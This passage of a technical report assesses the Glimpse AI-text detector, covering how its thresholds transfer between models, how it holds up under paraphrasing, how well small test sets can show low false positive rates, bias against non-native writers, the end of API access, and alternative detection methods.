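GPT-3.5 loses almost six points between the first column and the last, while the open baseline loses more than eight. Thresholds therefore transfer better with Glimpse, but they still aren't safe to reuse. GPT-3.5 reached an accuracy of only 0.782 on news written by GPT-4 when its threshold came from stories and biomedical answers. In the same kind of test, DNA-GPT fell to 0.572 on ChatGPT's text, which is little better than guessing.

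Bao and colleagues also set a threshold on text from ChatGPT and applied it to text from the other source models. With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, accuracy fell from 0.939 on ChatGPT to 0.865 on GPT-4 and 0.855 on Gemini. With GPT-4 as the scoring model, it fell from 0.920 on ChatGPT to 0.797 on Gemini. Accuracy fell much further with Babbage, from 0.918 to 0.656, and Babbage's average over all five source models (0.815) was slightly below that of the open baseline (0.816).

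The human texts come from the same samples in each of these tests, so nearly all the lost accuracy should come from machine texts that the detector missed. Machine texts make up half the total, so Babbage's 26-point drop in accuracy means it caught about 52 percentage points fewer of Gemini's texts than of ChatGPT's. An old threshold can therefore let most of a new model's text through while the false positive rate looks unchanged.

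All these thresholds maximized accuracy, which counts a false accusation and a missed machine text equally. With a shared threshold, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 0.939, so it misclassified 6.1% of texts. If most of those errors were false positives, it could have flagged as many as 12% of the human-written texts, so a university would need a much stricter threshold.

### Other languages and rewritten text

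Bao and colleagues also tested 150 pairs of human and ChatGPT texts in each of six other languages. GPT-3.5 separated the two almost perfectly in Urdu, Indonesian and Arabic, and scored 0.993 in Bulgarian, 0.991 in Chinese and only 0.856 in Russian. With all six languages pooled, GPT-3.5 scored 0.977, Babbage 0.895 and the open baseline 0.886, which suggests that the larger proprietary models are especially useful outside English.

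Bao and colleagues suggest that the models had too little training in Russian. This seems doubtful, because Urdu is much less common online and GPT-3.5 scored a perfect 1.000 on it. The type of text also differed between languages, with news for some, encyclopedia articles for Arabic and a separate collection for Russian, so the Russian texts may have been harder to judge.

Rewriting weakens the case for a large scoring model. Bao and colleagues used a program called DIPPER to rewrite ChatGPT's texts, changing mainly the wording in one test and mainly the order in another. The table shows the share of rewritten texts that each scoring model detected at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over the three types.

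| Scoring model | Changed wording | Changed order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo with GPT-J | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| Babbage | 54.0% | 68.4% |
| Davinci | 31.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.9% | 45.3% |

GPT-3.5 did worse than the open baseline in both paraphrasing tests, although it was much better on the original texts. Its results also varied widely by type of text. When the wording was changed, it caught 62% of stories but only 0.7% of news articles, or one in 150. Only Babbage withstood paraphrasing in both tests, and Davinci did so only when the order changed, although Bao and colleagues say the results prove that Glimpse withstands it. They did not report a result for GPT-4. They also found that the rewritten articles were harder to read, so a human reader might notice something the detector missed.

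### How low a false positive rate can the data show?

Bao and colleagues plot true positive rates against false positive rates on Mix3 for texts that nobody has rewritten. They find that GPT-4 is the best scorer at false positive rates between 1% and 10%, except on ChatGPT's text, where Babbage is best. They report that Babbage is consistently best at rates below 0.1% and recommend it for uses where false alarms must be very rare.

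The test set is too small to support that last finding. Mix3 contains 450 human texts, so one false positive is a rate of 1/450, or 0.22%. The only possible rate below that is zero, which requires a threshold above the score of every human text in the sample. A comparison at false positive rates below 0.1% therefore depends on each scoring model's highest-scoring human text, and a different sample could easily change how the models rank.

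Even a detector that flags none of 450 human texts could have an actual false positive rate of about 0.7%. By a standard rule, if an event never occurs in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 human texts with no false positives. The figures at a 1% false positive rate are also rough, because that rate amounts to four or five human texts on Mix3 and one or two in each of the paraphrasing tests, which had 150 human texts each.

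### What a flag means

The chance that a flagged text is machine-written also depends on how common machine-written texts are. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written, and the detector catches 54% of these at a 1% false positive rate, as Babbage did with the reworded texts. It correctly flags 54 essays, misses 46 and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human-written ones, so one in seven flagged essays is human-written.

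If only 20 of the 1,000 essays are machine-written, the same detector catches about 11 of them and still wrongly flags about 10 others, so almost half the flagged essays are human-written. A percentage such as the demo's 69% can therefore be right only for one mix of human and machine texts. For a teacher whose students rarely use chatbots, the actual probability is much lower.

### Non-native writers

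These examples assume that every honest student runs the same risk, which may not be true. Bao and colleagues warn that unsupervised use of detectors could be unfair to some groups, such as non-native writers, citing a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. In that study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders, as Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) report in *Different Time, Different Language*.

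The two groups of essays differ in more than the writers' first language, but word choice seems to be part of the cause. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors flagged far fewer of the Chinese students' essays after ChatGPT had made the vocabulary sound more native. Simplifying the American essays made the detectors flag more of them. A limited vocabulary makes each word easier to predict, and the detectors treated predictable words as a sign of machine writing.

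Later evidence is mixed. Al Ali and colleagues found that essays by non-native writers of Czech were less predictable than those by native pupils, probably because mistakes in the language's complicated word endings reduced predictability more than simple words increased it. None of the three kinds of detector they tested showed a systematic bias, but two were trained classifiers and the third was a closed commercial product, so the result doesn't show that Fast-DetectGPT is unbiased. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers of English only in texts under 300 words. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence of a similar problem for autistic writers.

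The most direct evidence on Fast-DetectGPT comes from *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), which tested 13 detectors on documents that non-native writers had sent to an English editing company. One of the three authors works there. Among documents from 2018 to 2022, most of which predate ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the versions that human editors had polished. Binoculars flagged almost none in either group.

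The 25.2% is not a fair estimate of what a careful user would see. Park and colleagues did not calibrate the detectors and had no native writers for comparison. Their formula puts the threshold for Fast-DetectGPT at zero, which is bound to flag many human texts, because human texts scored around zero in the original Fast-DetectGPT experiments. The increase after editing is more informative because the author and the content stayed the same. It suggests that paying for honest language help can make a student's writing look more machine-generated.

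None of these studies ran Glimpse, and a proprietary scoring model could make the problem better or worse. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, argues in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* that no single accuracy figure applies everywhere, because false positive rates vary so much with the tool, the sample and the settings. It cites one study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments, but by the $3/n$ rule the true false positive rate could still be almost 2%. A university that wants to use Glimpse would need to measure the false positive rate on its own students' work, separately for native and non-native writers, with enough texts from each group to detect a difference.

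## Whether Glimpse can still be run, and what other detectors do

A university would need a scoring model to make those measurements, and OpenAI has stopped offering the models that Bao and colleagues used. Glimpse can use other models if their API returns the probabilities it needs.

### What the API has to return

For every position in the submitted text, Glimpse needs the log probability of the actual token and the probability of at least one top-ranked token. Log probabilities for submitted text are called prompt log probabilities. Some chatbot APIs return log probabilities only for the tokens that the model generates, so a teacher who submits an essay to one of these gets log probabilities for the model's reply but not for the essay.

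The teacher could try to get around this by sending the essay in growing pieces. They would send "President" and request one new token with its top alternatives, then do the same with "President Joe", and so on. A 200-token essay would take 200 requests. Because each request repeats all the earlier text, the teacher would submit about 20,000 tokens instead of 200.

The bigger problem is with rare words, because the API doesn't return the probability of the essay's next word if it is not among the listed alternatives. With the three visible probabilities after "President", the teacher would know only that any other word had a probability of at most 0.11. A word with a true probability of 0.002 scores −3.8 with the geometric tail, but it would score only about −0.3 if the teacher assumed 0.11. Rare words are some of the best evidence that a person wrote a text, so assuming 0.11 would make human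 texts look more machine-written. A chat model might also reply to "President" as if it were a message instead of continuing the sentence.

Log probabilities for generated tokens, which a chat API can provide, have other uses. Bao and colleagues suggest that Glimpse could also complete the distributions for these tokens, and that the results might help indicate how much of a model's answer is hallucinated, or made up.

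### How access ended

The type of interface Glimpse needs was already being phased out when the method appeared. In 2023, OpenAI labelled its completion interface "legacy" and said it did not plan to release new public models there. Babbage and Davinci, which replaced several older models in January 2024, were among the last models added. Bao and colleagues accessed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the completion interface on Microsoft's Azure.

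Microsoft then retired Babbage and Davinci from Azure on January 27, 2025, less than two months after the Glimpse paper came out. On February 13, it retired one of the two versions of GPT-3.5 that Bao and colleagues had used, and it scheduled the other for retirement on November 11, 2025.

OpenAI still offered Babbage and Davinci directly, and Bao and colleagues had already checked that Babbage gave the same results there as on Azure. On February 10, 2025, they announced a demo that people could run online or on their own computers. The online demo uses Davinci, which Azure had retired two weeks earlier, so it presumably relied on OpenAI directly. They uploaded a version to Hugging Face on February 26 and were still correcting it in mid-March. In April they announced free API access to their detectors. They later noted in the project's README that OpenAI and Azure had ended the completion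 interface for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which left only Davinci and Babbage.

OpenAI had one other model on its completion interface, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. It was not a substitute because, according to developers, OpenAI had stopped returning log probabilities for text submitted to it.

In September 2025, OpenAI gave notice that it would close all three models on September 28, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The page also gave October 23 as the closing date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, including versions labelled as completion models.

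The shutdown almost certainly went ahead. The website endoflife.date, which tracks when software loses support, lists Babbage and Davinci as having ended on September 28, though it may be repeating OpenAI's schedule. By November 18, OpenAI had removed both models from its list of upcoming retirements, as expected after a shutdown. OpenAI's reference page for the completion interface is misleading on this point. On November 8, it still included instructions for getting the top five probabilities for a submitted text, but the only models listed there were the three due to close in September.

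Under OpenAI's retirement policy, some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. Researchers who saved the API's output can also recompute old scores with a different estimator or threshold, but they can't score new texts. Other teams can no longer repeat the published experiments through OpenAI's standard API, so any independent test of Glimpse with these scoring models would have to predate the shutdown or use saved data.

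### Other places to find a scoring model

Anthropic and Google also offer interfaces that accept requests written for OpenAI's, but neither looks promising for Glimpse. The Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log probability field as always empty. In the first post of a Google developer forum thread, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a user reports getting an error after asking Gemini 2.0 Flash for log probabilities. Either company, or a smaller one, could still offer what Glimpse needs through a different interface. Anyone looking for one would need to check that it returns log probabilities for the prompt, since "logprobs" may cover only the model's replies.

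Glimpse might also run on services that host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Together AI returns up to 20 alternatives per token through its chat interface, but only for the tokens in the reply. Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* page describes settings very similar to OpenAI's old ones, including an option to return the submitted text and a limit of five top probabilities. If Fireworks AI also returns log probabilities for the submitted text, Glimpse should run there with few changes. A user can check this by submitting one sentence and seeing whether the response includes a log probability for each token in that sentence.

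Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware doesn't need Glimpse, because they can read the model's full distribution at every position. They can also add a separate sampling model, which Glimpse doesn't allow. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, so users can again score text with a fairly recent OpenAI model.

Glimpse could still save money with very large open-weight models. Running a model with hundreds of billions of parameters requires several expensive processors, while a host charges only for the tokens a user submits. A university with a few hundred essays to check might therefore prefer to use a hosted model and have Glimpse estimate the token probabilities the host doesn't return.

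Newer and larger open models did not always do better in the Glimpse tests, so it is much less clear which one to choose. Users would have to compare several, each with and without a prompt, on texts like the ones they plan to check.

### Detectors that use open models

Glimpse tries to solve the mismatch between a small open scoring model and the large closed model that wrote the text by scoring with a closed model. DALD (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the open model more like the closed one. It fine-tunes the open model, or trains it further, on texts written by the closed model so that it predicts such texts better. An existing detector such as Fast-DetectGPT then uses the fine-tuned model's full distribution.

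DALD needs only text from the source model, so the end of the completion interface doesn't affect it. But it requires some training and a collection of suitable texts, and both may need updating when a new chatbot becomes popular.

Binoculars, the two-model detector by Hans and colleagues, adjusts for how hard a text's subject is to predict, without trying to imitate the source model. If a student asks a chatbot for a story about a rodent who studies black holes, the story will contain unlikely words, and a detector without access to the request may count them as a sign of human writing. Binoculars corrects for this by dividing the text's average surprise (the negative of its log probability per token) by the average surprise expected from the models' own predictions.

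Suppose two stories both have an average surprise of 3.0, so likelihood alone would give them the same score. If the models' predictions for the first story have a surprise of 3.4, the ratio is 0.88, which points towards machine writing. If the predictions for the second story have a surprise of 2.9, the ratio is 1.03, which points towards a human writer.

IRM, short for implicit reward model, also compares two models, but it uses a base model and the version of it that has been trained to follow instructions. The score is the difference between the log probabilities they give the text:

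$$r(x) = \log p_{\text{instruct}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

If a 200-token answer has a log probability of −380 under the instruction-tuned model and −420 under the base model, the difference is 40, or 0.2 per token. An essay on an obscure subject might get −570 and −560, a difference of −10. The obscure subject lowers the log probability under both models, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect. The remaining difference largely reflects the extra training, which chatbots from different companies have in common. This fits Bao and colleagues' suggestion that such training pushed ChatGPT towards high-probability tokens and so made its text easier to detect.

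Most of these scores are totals or averages, which ignore the order of the tokens. A passage with log probabilities of −2, −2, −2, −2 has the same average as one with −0.5, −3.5, −0.5, −3.5, although the second is much less even. Xu, Wang and colleagues proposed Lastde in *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences*. It treats the log probabilities as a time series and combines the text's overall likelihood with a measure of how varied the local patterns are, because human writing tends to fluctuate more.

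IRM and the basic version of Lastde need only the log probability of each actual token, so they would work without Glimpse on any API that returns log probabilities for the prompt, provided that IRM could access both of its models. Like Glimpse, they would fail on an API that returns them only for generated text.

Like Glimpse, Markov-informed calibration is an add-on for existing detectors, but it corrects the token scores instead of estimating missing probabilities. A single token is weak evidence of who wrote a text, and its score can be far off by chance. Neighbouring tokens usually have the same author, so the method adjusts each score using the scores around it. In a much simplified version, a token that scores −0.9 between neighbours that score 0.6 and 0.5 might move halfway towards their average, to about −0.2. The correction should help most where the scores are noisy. It could make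 detection worse where a student has inserted one machine-written sentence into their own paragraph, since the surrounding text would pull that sentence's scores towards the human side.

### Separating ideas from wording

None of these methods distinguishes a student who asks a chatbot to polish their own essay from one who has it write the essay and then rewords the result. A detector that looks only at token probabilities may flag the first student, because much of the wording is the machine's, and miss the second, who supplied much of the wording but not the ideas. Most universities would consider the second case more serious.

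Glimpse often misses machine-written text that has been reworded. In 2025, Bao, Zhang and others at Westlake University addressed this weakness with a detector that assesses a text's content separately from its expression. They found that superficial rewriting changes content less than wording, so content is useful evidence when someone has paraphrased a machine's text. The detector could also be fairer to students who write their own essays and pay for language help, but only if the university accepts such help and sets its rules accordingly.

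### Methods that need no token probabilities

Some methods, such as DNA-GPT, can still use the newest closed models because they need only the text a model writes. DNA-GPT is slower and less accurate than Glimpse, however. A cheaper method is to ask a chatbot whether a machine wrote the text. Bao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bhattacharjee and Liu as evidence that this does not reliably identify text from ChatGPT or GPT-4. The models in that study are now well out of date, so newer ones might do better, but a chatbot's answer still has no known false positive rate.

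Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. They can pick up patterns that nobody has described in a formula, and they don't need access to the source model to run. But Bao and colleagues warn that they can become too specialised in the subjects, languages and source models they were trained on. For example, a classifier trained on news articles by GPT-4 might do poorly on a biology essay by a newer model. Zero-shot detectors avoid this kind of training but still have part of the problem, because their thresholds also transfer badly between types of text and source models.

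Watermarking changes the text as the model generates it. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the preceding token determines a random division of the vocabulary into two groups, and the model slightly favours one of them, called the green list. A reader won't notice, but a program that knows the rule can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a 200-token text without a watermark should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is

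$$z = \frac{140 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 5.7$$

standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance. The false positive rate therefore follows mainly from the design of the watermark, and a writer's limited vocabulary should matter much less than it does for Glimpse.

Watermarking only works if someone adds the watermark when the model writes the text. Bao and colleagues point out that outsiders can't do this with a proprietary model. Its owner could, but a student could then switch to a model without a watermark, such as an open-weight one on their own computer.

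Choosing between these methods would require tests on the kind of text people now get from chatbots. In the Glimpse tests, models continued the openings of human articles and stories, which few students would ask a chatbot to do. In *C-ReD*, Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead built a benchmark of Chinese text from real-world prompts. Tests like this are a better guide for a university, especially if they include the chatbots its students use and essays of the length it assigns.
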